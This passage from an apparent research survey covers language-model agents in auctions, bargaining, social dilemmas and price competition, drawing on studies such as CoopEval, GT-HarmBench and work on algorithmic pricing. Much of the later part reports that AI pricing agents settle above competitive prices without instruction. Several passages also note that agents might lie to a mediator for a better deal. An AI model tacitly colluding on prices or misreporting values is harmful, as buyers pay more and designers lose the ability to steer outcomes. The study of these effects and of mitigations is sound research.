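| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information lowered efficiency for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also lowered efficiency by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six combinations of different models tested.

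The auction still matched the right traders. If every profitable pair had traded, efficiency would have been over 99 percent for every model. But with full information, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers offered less in nine, and as a result many bids were lower than the asks. Efficiency fell most in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade was worth a lot, because traders there had the largest gains to compete over.

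### Whether theory predicts the drop

When traders know each other's values, the obstacle to efficient trade in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is gone. An efficient equilibrium is then possible, but efficiency may not rise, because the same rules can also have inefficient equilibria.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 20 meets a buyer with a value of 80, and both know these numbers. If both name 50, they trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price. If the seller asks 80 and the buyer bids 20, they don't trade, and again neither can gain by changing only their own price. In other equilibria, they sometimes trade. In this table, the seller's gain comes first.

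| | Buyer bids 30 | Buyer bids 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 30 | 10, 50 | 30, 30 |
| Seller asks 70 | 0, 0 | 50, 10 |

If each trader picks the greedier price two thirds of the time, each earns about 16.7 on average from either price, and no other price earns more. They fail to trade four times in nine, so efficiency is 56 percent.

So theory allows the drop but does not predict it or explain why Opus lost 30 points and Sonnet less than 2. The agents may not have been playing an equilibrium, since Erdogan and colleagues ran every model with low reasoning effort and did not compare the bids with best responses. In the terms of the first section, the double auction with full information achieves partial but not full implementation.

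Theory gives a more precise prediction when agents take turns. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over one item with a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so whoever started could also make the final offer. If both know the values, the responder should accept any final offer that leaves them a small gain. The starter can therefore demand nearly all the gain from the trade, and the two should always agree.

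With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction. Its sellers took 97.3 percent of the gains when they sent the first message and 0.4 percent when they responded. With four messages, full information helped the agents reach efficient outcomes, raising GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent, though the deals became much less even.

Longer conversations mostly moved the models away from the theoretical division. With six messages, the starter could still make the last offer, but when GPT-5.1 sellers started, they took only 74.5 percent. Opus 5.5's deals were close to even, while Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7 percent.

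### When agents barter

Agents that bargain greedily when bartering can shrink the total gains from trade, whereas greedy bargaining over the price of a single item changes only how the two sides split the gains, provided they still agree. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with agents that exchanged two goods, X and Y. In one of their markets, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 40 and each Y at 60. Agent B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each X at 90 and each Y at 10.

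| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| A gives 2 X for 3 Y | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 140 | 60 | 200 |

If agent A knows only that agent B prefers good X to good Y, an even exchange is an obvious proposal, but if A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from giving up three Y for one X. GPT-6 Sol's efficiency fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent when agents had exact values instead of rankings. In markets where B had more room to propose such uneven trades, B's gain rose by 11 percent of the possible total while A's fell by 22 percent.

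Exact values helped other models find better exchanges, raising Claude Sonnet 5's efficiency from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. With ten goods, where good exchanges are harder to find, exact values improved results for nine of the ten models but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's.

A designer could try to get the benefits of exact values without the greed by giving the values only to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues did this with a third copy of the model, which proposed a trade that both agents could accept or reject, and the results were close to the maximum. In a real market, though, the mediator would have to ask the agents for their values, and they might lie to get a better deal. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to bargaining through a mediator when both sides' values are private.

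### The same fairness rule with different estimates

The theorem also assumes that traders know their own values, but agents may have only an estimate, as in Project Swap. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows how having only an estimate can block a trade even when both owners want the same division.

Suppose both owners think the buyer should keep 30 percent of an item's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and asks $70. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90, so it will pay at most $63 and refuses. If the item cost the seller $40, both sides would have gained from a price of $60. In general, if the seller's rule leaves the buyer a share η and the buyer's agent requires a share σ, they trade only if

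(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate.

When the two shares are equal, the trade fails if the seller's agent estimates a higher value than the buyer's agent does. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. Evidence for the higher estimate might persuade the buyer's agent to pay more. The seller could also leave more room for disagreement, for example by offering the buyer 40 percent. It would then ask $60, and the buyer's agent would accept.

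## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in social dilemmas

Agents can know each other's payoffs exactly and still reach an outcome they would all like to avoid. This happens in a *social dilemma*, where everyone gains if everyone cooperates, but each agent does better by not cooperating. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

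| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with an efficiency of 50 percent. Unlike in the format game from the first section, the designed outcome is not an equilibrium, so the designer has to change the game.

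Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts as ways to get language models to cooperate in social dilemmas. All four leave the agents free to defect, and none brings in value from outside the game. Exchanging promises, having one agent commit first, or having a third party recommend an action to each agent can't work in theory, because defection stays dominant and still gives an agent a payoff 1 higher than cooperating.

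### Repetition

If the agents meet again, an agent that defects now can lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. An agent that plays *grim trigger* cooperates until any agent defects, and then always defects.

Against such an agent, cooperating in every round earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which is 2/(1 − δ). Defecting straight away earns 3, and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

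2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The same calculation applies to an agent that waits before defecting. The threat is also credible, because once each agent expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating.

A gentler strategy punishes a defection for three rounds and then cooperates again. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next three rounds, so the punishment deters defection only if δ + δ² + δ³ is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.54.

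The agents must not know when the game will end. If they know that round ten is the last, both will defect in it whatever has happened before. Then they have nothing to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Grim trigger illustrates what game theorists call *folk theorems*, because they knew the basic result before anyone published it. If δ is high enough, agents can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which both agents always cooperate, and another in which they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5. Both require δ to be at least 1/2. Repetition adds these equilibria but doesn't remove the one in which both always defect. Competing sellers can use the same threats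 to keep prices high, as the next section describes.

### Reputation

Agents in a large market may rarely meet the same partner twice. But if they can see a new partner's record, an agent that defects on one partner can lose the cooperation of the next.

Reputations can be hard to interpret because a defection may be a punishment. Suppose agent Q defects on a partner that cooperated, and agent R, which meets Q next, defects to punish it. Agent S then meets R and sees that R defected. If S punishes R for this, R would have done better not to punish Q. S can excuse R if it can also see what Q did earlier.

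Under a rule known as *standing*, every agent starts out good and turns bad if it defects on a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones, and defecting on a bad partner does not make an agent bad. To apply the rule, agents need to know about their partners' earlier partners, those partners' partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues tested a long record with this information and a short record that covers only the partner's own rounds. With the short record, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on punishments that agents would rather not carry out.

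### A mediator that acts for the agents

The third mechanism lets agents hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they can all see beforehand. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf. These are one agent's payoffs:

| The agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
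| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, so it is a dominant strategy. If both agents delegate, each gets 2. The plan works because the mediator protects an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator always cooperated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and an agent would do better by defecting.

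### A contract with payments

Agents can also agree to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose that any agent that defects must pay the other 2.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the contract in force, each agent does better by 1 if it cooperates, whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 1 would work, because an agent saves 1 by defecting. But if defecting actually saved an owner 3, a payment of 2 would be too small, so whoever writes the contract has to know roughly how much the owners would gain by defecting.

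Contracts also require someone to enforce the payments, and something of value that the agents can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that agents do not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can commit to payments on its own. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, a contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

### What the theorem guarantees

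Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all these mechanisms. If a game with finitely many agents and actions has a Nash equilibrium s\* and a combination of actions *a* that gives every agent more than s\* does, then the agents can get the payoffs of *a* in a *subgame perfect equilibrium* with a mediator or a contract, and also with repetition or a long record if δ is high enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies are best responses from every point in the game, including points that the agents would reach only if somebody deviated, which rules out empty threats.

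The proof follows the examples above. Under repetition, the agents play *a* and switch permanently to s\* if anyone deviates. The mediator plays *a* if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays s\* for the agents that delegated. The contract pays each agent a large sum for playing its part of *a*, and the payments cancel out when every agent does so.

This is only partial implementation, because everyone defecting throughout is still a subgame perfect equilibrium in all the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues study. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that will always defect. If the other agent defects, delegating to the mediator earns 1, the same as defecting. An agent that expects the other to reject the contract has no reason to sign it.

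### Ruling out the bad equilibria

For full implementation, the designer has to eliminate every equilibrium that leads to an unwanted outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom explain in *Implementation Theory* (2002) why making honest reporting an equilibrium isn't enough. Suppose three or more agents all know the true state, and the designer asks them to report it and ignores a single dissenting report. When the others all agree, no agent can change the outcome alone, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth and also for everyone to tell the same lie.

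Eric Maskin showed in the 1970s when a designer can avoid such equilibria. The designed outcomes must satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that if *a* is a designed outcome and the agents' preferences change without *a* falling below any other outcome in anyone's ranking, *a* must still be a designed outcome. Monotonicity is necessary because, if *a* is an equilibrium outcome, no agent can get an outcome it prefers by deviating. That remains true after the change, so *a* is still an equilibrium outcome, and full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be a designed one.

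The energy example in the first section passes this test. The authority wants oil in state 1 but not in state 2, and Alice's ranking of oil drops from second place to last. A designer who wants the greatest total value can fail it. Suppose project P is worth 5 to one agent and nothing to another, while project Q is worth nothing to the first and 3 to the second. The designer wants P. If Q's value to the second agent rises to 9, the designer wants Q instead, but neither agent's ranking of the two projects has changed. When the options include payments, the second agent's ranking does change, because it would now rather have Q and pay 4 than have P for free, and before it preferred P for free.

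Monotonicity is a strong condition in voting. Under the assumptions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, only a dictatorial rule is monotonic.

With at least three agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the designed outcomes satisfy *no veto power*, which means that they include any outcome that all agents, or all but one, like best. This condition holds when agents divide up goods and always want more, because two agents can't both get everything.

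In a common version of the proof, every agent announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. The mechanism then applies three rules:

1. If all agents announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and it is a designed outcome for those preferences, they get it.
2. If one agent dissents, it gets the outcome it names only if the others' announcement implies that it likes that outcome no better than the agreed one. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
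3. In every other case, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it named.

Suppose the agents agree on a lie that leads to an outcome *a*, which the designer does not want under their true preferences. By monotonicity, at least one agent truly prefers some outcome *b* to *a* but does not prefer it under the reported preferences. That agent can dissent, name *b* and get it, so the lie is not an equilibrium. If the agents disagree more widely, any of them can get its favourite outcome by announcing a higher number than the rest. An equilibrium outcome must then be the favourite of all of them, or all but one, and the no-veto-power condition makes any such outcome a designed one.

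Economists have objected to the contest over numbers, which the proof uses to eliminate bad equilibria, because agents have no best choice when they can always name a higher number. Later researchers replaced the contest with finite mechanisms that use lotteries and small payments. The messages are also long, and *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem* shortens them by having each agent announce only its own preferences and one neighbour's, along with an outcome and a number smaller than the number of agents.

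Maskin and Sjostrom discuss two further problems with such mechanisms. First, some of the most general mechanisms threaten agents with outcomes that are bad for everyone, such as destroying useful goods, and the threat fails if the agents can renegotiate afterwards. Second, it is unclear how agents would learn to play the right equilibrium. Under some evolutionary processes, they can end up at the wrong one even when the mechanism gives them good reasons to avoid it.

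Partly specified objectives also weaken the proof, because an agent that can't compare *b* with *a* has no reason to dissent from the lie. The agents also need to know one another's preferences, which is unlikely if each works from a private prompt.

Maskin's theorem doesn't apply directly to *CoopEval*. The theorem assumes a designer who writes the whole game, whereas the four mechanisms in *CoopEval* only add options to a game in which agents can still defect. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models cooperate under these mechanisms.

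### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. They played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs above.
- In the public goods game, three agents each keep 1 unit or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Each contributed unit returns only 0.5 to its contributor.
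- In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which leads both to 2.
- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The second agent always earns more by keeping them, so the first should not invest.

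Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism, except that under reputation the models changed partners every round. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and the agents saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted and played under the winning design.

Each agent's prompt included the instruction to "maximize your total points" and listed the points for every outcome. The objectives were therefore fully specified, so incomplete objectives can't explain any failure to cooperate.

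This table shows the percentage of the gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0 percent is universal defection and 100 percent is universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
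| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected nearly every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the exception. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

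The contract's lead over the mediator comes from the public goods game, the only one with three agents. In the other three games, the contract and the mediator average 78 and 77 percent. Under the mediator, one agent that doesn't delegate can end cooperation. If each agent independently delegates 80 percent of the time, two agents both delegate 64 percent of the time, but three all delegate only 51 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. A contract also needs every agent's signature, but the agents signed more reliably than they delegated, and 94 percent of the contracts proposed for the public goods game made contributing a dominant strategy.

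The averages hide large differences between owners. Under contracts, GPT-4o achieved 45 percent of the gain from cooperation and Gemini without reasoning achieved 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That figure varied widely between runs, but it shows that a contract can raise the total payoff while leaving a signatory worse off.

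### Selection among models

Owners might switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary biology in which successful types become more common. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and the multiplicative weights rule from the section on bidding agents then updates each model's share based on its average payoff against the current population.

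Without a mechanism, the share of the gain from cooperation fell from 7 to 2 percent after 1,000 simulation steps, because the more cooperative models earned less and disappeared. The share rose from 59 to 99 percent with repetition and reached about 100 percent with mediators and contracts. Under these mechanisms, models that cooperated with each other earned more than those that didn't, so the defectors declined. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change constantly under that mechanism and there is no separate payoff for each pair of models.

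The result under repetition depends on the starting population. Suppose that some agents play grim trigger and the rest always defect. With δ at 0.8, a pair plays five rounds on average, which gives these total payoffs:

| | Against grim trigger | Against an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Grim trigger earns more than defection only if it makes up over a quarter of the population. Below that, replicator dynamics would eliminate it and lead to universal defection. The mediator described above has no such threshold. Delegating to it earns the same as defecting when the other agent doesn't delegate and more when the other agent does, so delegation spreads from any positive share of the population. The first agents to arrive should therefore concern a designer more when cooperation relies on repetition than when it relies on the mediator.

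The simulation also reuses the experiment's payoffs. The models in it don't learn, and no owner can introduce a new model that exploits the cooperative ones.

### Why reputation did worst

In theory, reputation can support full cooperation in these games, and a long record should work better than a short one, but several things went wrong in practice.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when no agent had a record, all the models except Gemini failed to cooperate 50 to 100 percent of the time. Their next partners saw this and usually retaliated, with models defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

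The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so an agent in such a population has little reason to protect its reputation.

Results were lower with the long record, even though it gave the models more information. With a short record in the prisoner's dilemma, the share of the gain achieved fell from 54 to 41 to 32 percent as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. Theory predicts the opposite, since a longer future makes a reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. They also point out that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions when partners keep changing. Under repetition, the damage stays within one group.

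Records did help when the agents had less reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation pays best and is already an equilibrium, like choosing A in the format game. The average payoff out of 5 was 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, and at least 4.9 with either kind of record. So the best mechanism for a social dilemma may be a poor choice for a coordination problem, where weaker models can struggle with a complicated contract they don't need.

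### Messages, penalties and advice in realistic scenarios

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,535 two-agent games written as stories about AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The games fall into six types, and 490 of them are prisoner's dilemmas. The stories rank the outcomes for the narrator but also describe harm to other people, and they don't tell the model to maximise a score, so they specify its objective much less fully than *CoopEval* does.

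In most of the tests, each model played against itself. Across 15 models, the two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of all games and cooperated in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, both sides defected in about 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98 percent to zero. The cooperation in the stories came from how the models interpreted an open-ended task, and it disappeared when the task was only about points. This probably explains why the models in *CoopEval* defected so often.

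It also left the cooperative models open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation was 44 percentage points lower against other models than against itself.

Cobben and colleagues then tested six models after adding a few sentences to the stories to represent five mechanisms, with reference to the action that would give both sides a good result. Without these sentences, the models reached the highest total payoff in 62 percent of games and an equilibrium in 44 percent.

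| Mechanism | Content of the added text | Change in equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side intends to take the action | +8 points |
| Contract | A binding contract commits the other side to the action | +10 points |
| Payment | The other side will pay you to take the action | −5 points |
| Penalty | You must pay a penalty if you don't take the action | −2 points |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you take the action | −2 points |

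All five texts made the models reach the highest total more often. The gain was largest for mediators, at 31 points, and smallest for contracts, at 3 points, although contracts had done best in *CoopEval*.

The two experiments used "contract" and "mediator" to mean different things. A contract in *CoopEval* penalises each agent for its own defection. A contract in *GT-HarmBench* commits only the other agent, and in a prisoner's dilemma an agent that knows its partner must cooperate still earns more by defecting (3) than by cooperating (2). The *GT-HarmBench* mediator only gives advice, which can't change what a self-interested agent should do in that game, so the models probably followed it because they tend to accept recommendations from a respected expert. A designer could use this tendency, but an owner might remove it by telling the agent to maximise the owner's payoff.

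Cobben and colleagues identified the equilibria from the original payoffs, but payments and penalties change those payoffs. A large enough penalty for defecting, for example, makes cooperation the equilibrium of the new game. The lower rates of equilibrium play with payments and penalties therefore don't necessarily mean that players made mistakes.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 26 percent when the models could send messages and 38 percent when they could write contracts. Each side read that the other would swerve, and the best reply to that is to go straight, so both often did. Nothing enforced the contracts, which existed only in the text. If a designer enforced both contracts, the drivers would have to swerve and would never crash, but messages would still be risky because they don't bind anyone.

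## Pricing agents that settle above the competitive price

The mechanisms in the last section help agents cooperate. When the agents are competing sellers, cooperation usually raises prices for buyers, so the designer wants to prevent it, and the designed outcome is the competitive price. Several kinds of pricing agent settle above that price even though nobody has told them to.

### A market with two sellers

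Many of the experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices at the same time in every period. For every 100 customers, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents buying nothing. The *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, about 1.47. The *monopoly price*, which gives the sellers the highest total profit, is about 1.92. This table shows what each side gains per 100 customers.

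| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 45.7 |

When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, buyers lose more than half their gain and efficiency falls from 99 to 85 percent. Monopoly pricing is unstable in a single period because a seller whose rival charges 1.92 earns most by charging 1.66 (last row).

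If the sellers meet repeatedly, the grim-trigger threat from the last section can keep both prices at 1.92. A seller that undercuts gains 7.4 once and then loses 11.5 in every later period, so the threat works if the sellers' discount factor δ is at least about 0.39. Patient sellers can also sustain any price between 1.47 and 1.92, so theory doesn't determine which price they will reach.

### Q-learning sellers

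Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning algorithms in this market. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. It kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After earning profit π and reaching the new pair s′, it updated the estimate:

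Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the weight on new information, and the maximum is over the prices a′ an algorithm could charge next. The algorithms chose prices at random early on and increasingly picked the one with the highest estimate. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance.

The two algorithms earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring, depending on the settings for learning and exploration. To find out why neither undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases.

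The size of the response also suggests punishment. After a forced cut to only 1.74, both sellers went down to about 1.55 in the next period, and a system simply drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to lower prices further. The algorithms priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or gave very little weight to future profits, and either condition makes profitable punishment impossible.

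The profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The algorithms typically took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in real pricing.

### Two wordings for language-model sellers

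Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents played 300 periods in the same market. Each agent saw the notes it had written to itself and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It was not told the demand formula or whether its rival was a computer.

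Every prompt stated that the agent's top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit, and encouraged it to explore different strategies. The rest of the prompt had two versions. The "profit" version included the instruction that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

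Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods of each run. Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, prices averaged 1.69, which gave the sellers 55 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. The profit wording produced significantly higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

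The undercutting sentence did not give the agents new information. When the researchers asked agents with the profit wording whether a lower price would usually sell more, they said yes 20 times out of 20. But in their plans, these agents raised concerns about price wars more often than the other group did. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.04. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

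Wording had a similar effect in a repeated first-price auction between two bidders with the same value for the item. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

These results are evidence about partly specified objectives because the owner's goal in both versions, long-run profit, leaves open how much to weigh next year against today and how much profit to risk on experiments. A price cut that raises profit today but may start a price war could count as undermining profitability or as a sensible experiment. The market has many equilibria, and the wording seems to affect which one the agents move towards, so a designer can't predict the price just from knowing that every owner wants profit.

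Another prompt was based on the undercutting wording but included the statement that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Economists would expect impatience to lower prices, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. However, the statement does not specify how strong the preference is. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and in theory that seller is patient enough to sustain the monopoly price.

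### Later models and different set-ups

Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit wording in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level, and the sellers got 43 percent of the extra monopoly profit.

Garra (2026) also found, in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, that the profit wording led to higher prices with DeepSeek-V3.1. But with the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level, and only 29 percent of runs ended above it. The difference between the wordings is therefore better supported than the claim that both raise prices above that level.

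In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an exact discount factor, 0.95 for "patient" agents and 0 for "myopic" ones. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table's competitive prices for three or more sellers come from extending the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 |
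| Two myopic | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 |

The first two rows suggest that the agents respond to impatience when an owner states it precisely. The effect of hiding past prices also fits the theory, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. In the two-seller market, if the rival detects a cut only a quarter of the time, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to 0.72.

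With five sellers, the agents' average price was about 15 percent above the competitive price of 1.31. Keppo and colleagues instead compare the average with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. It is only 3 percent above that, so they conclude that high prices break down with five sellers. With three sellers, the average price was 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for that number of sellers.

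Prices fell to between 1.51 and 1.58 when a patient language model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, but stayed at 1.78 when the patient model was paired with a smaller language model. A study of German petrol stations that Keppo and colleagues cite may be a real-world parallel. It found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

The way a firm connects the model to its market also affects whether prices stay above the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that saw the raw price history and named one price every period could keep prices high against each other. Agents that read a summary and set probabilities for a range of prices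 every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who checked only the model and the prompt would miss this difference. Bichler and colleagues suggest that raw histories make a shared high price easy to see and maintain, while summaries lead agents to search for whatever prices have recently been profitable.

### Punishment, failed learning or commitment

Economists disagree about whether these high prices count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow Joseph Harrington in using the word only for prices that sellers sustain through rewards and punishments. Others use it for any price above the competitive level, since that is what harms buyers. The effect of better algorithms depends on the cause of the high prices. They should bring prices down if the current algorithms have failed to learn, but may keep prices up if the current ones have learned to punish.

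There is good evidence that some high prices come from poor learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews earlier research in which apparent collusion came from too little exploration. It also cites a finding that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns from the profits other prices would have earned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices permanently without a punishment scheme, so tests that look for punishment can miss them.

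The forced price cuts are strong evidence of punishment in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The evidence for language models is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that agents charged less after their rival had charged less, especially with the profit wording. But a seller that only wanted to maximize its profit in the current period would do the same. In this market, its best price falls from 1.66 to 1.55 when the rival's falls from 1.92 to 1.65. Garra found the stronger response with the undercutting wording, where prices were lower. This is hard to reconcile with punishment being the main cause of high prices. The experiment with altered notes shows that fear of a price war raises prices, but only by 0.04, while the gap to be explained is 0.2 or more.

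High prices can also arise when nobody makes threats and both sellers respond sensibly to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that very simple strategies can support such prices in equilibrium. Suppose one seller always charges 1.64 and the other learns its best reply, which is about 1.55. They earn 23.7 and 29.5 respectively, while each would earn 22.3 at the competitive price. The first seller gains without punishing its rival because it commits to a price and the rival adapts, much as owners in the bidding section gained by misreporting to their own agents.

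Keppo and colleagues' pairing of a patient agent with a myopic one may be an example of this. In a typical run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60, although threats about the future should not affect a myopic seller.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that this outcome isn't collusion because only one of the two sellers is behaving non-competitively. Buyers pay more whether or not it counts as collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels as two firms that care only about current profit update their algorithms independently.

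### Warnings, charges and new competitors

US law generally treats high prices as collusion only if the sellers have agreed on them, so it may not cover any of these cases. A designer can instead try to change the market. Garra tested three ways of doing so, with seven runs for each wording:

| Change to the market | Price, profit wording | Price, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
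| The prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| A charge that grows with past overpricing | 1.51 | 1.43 |
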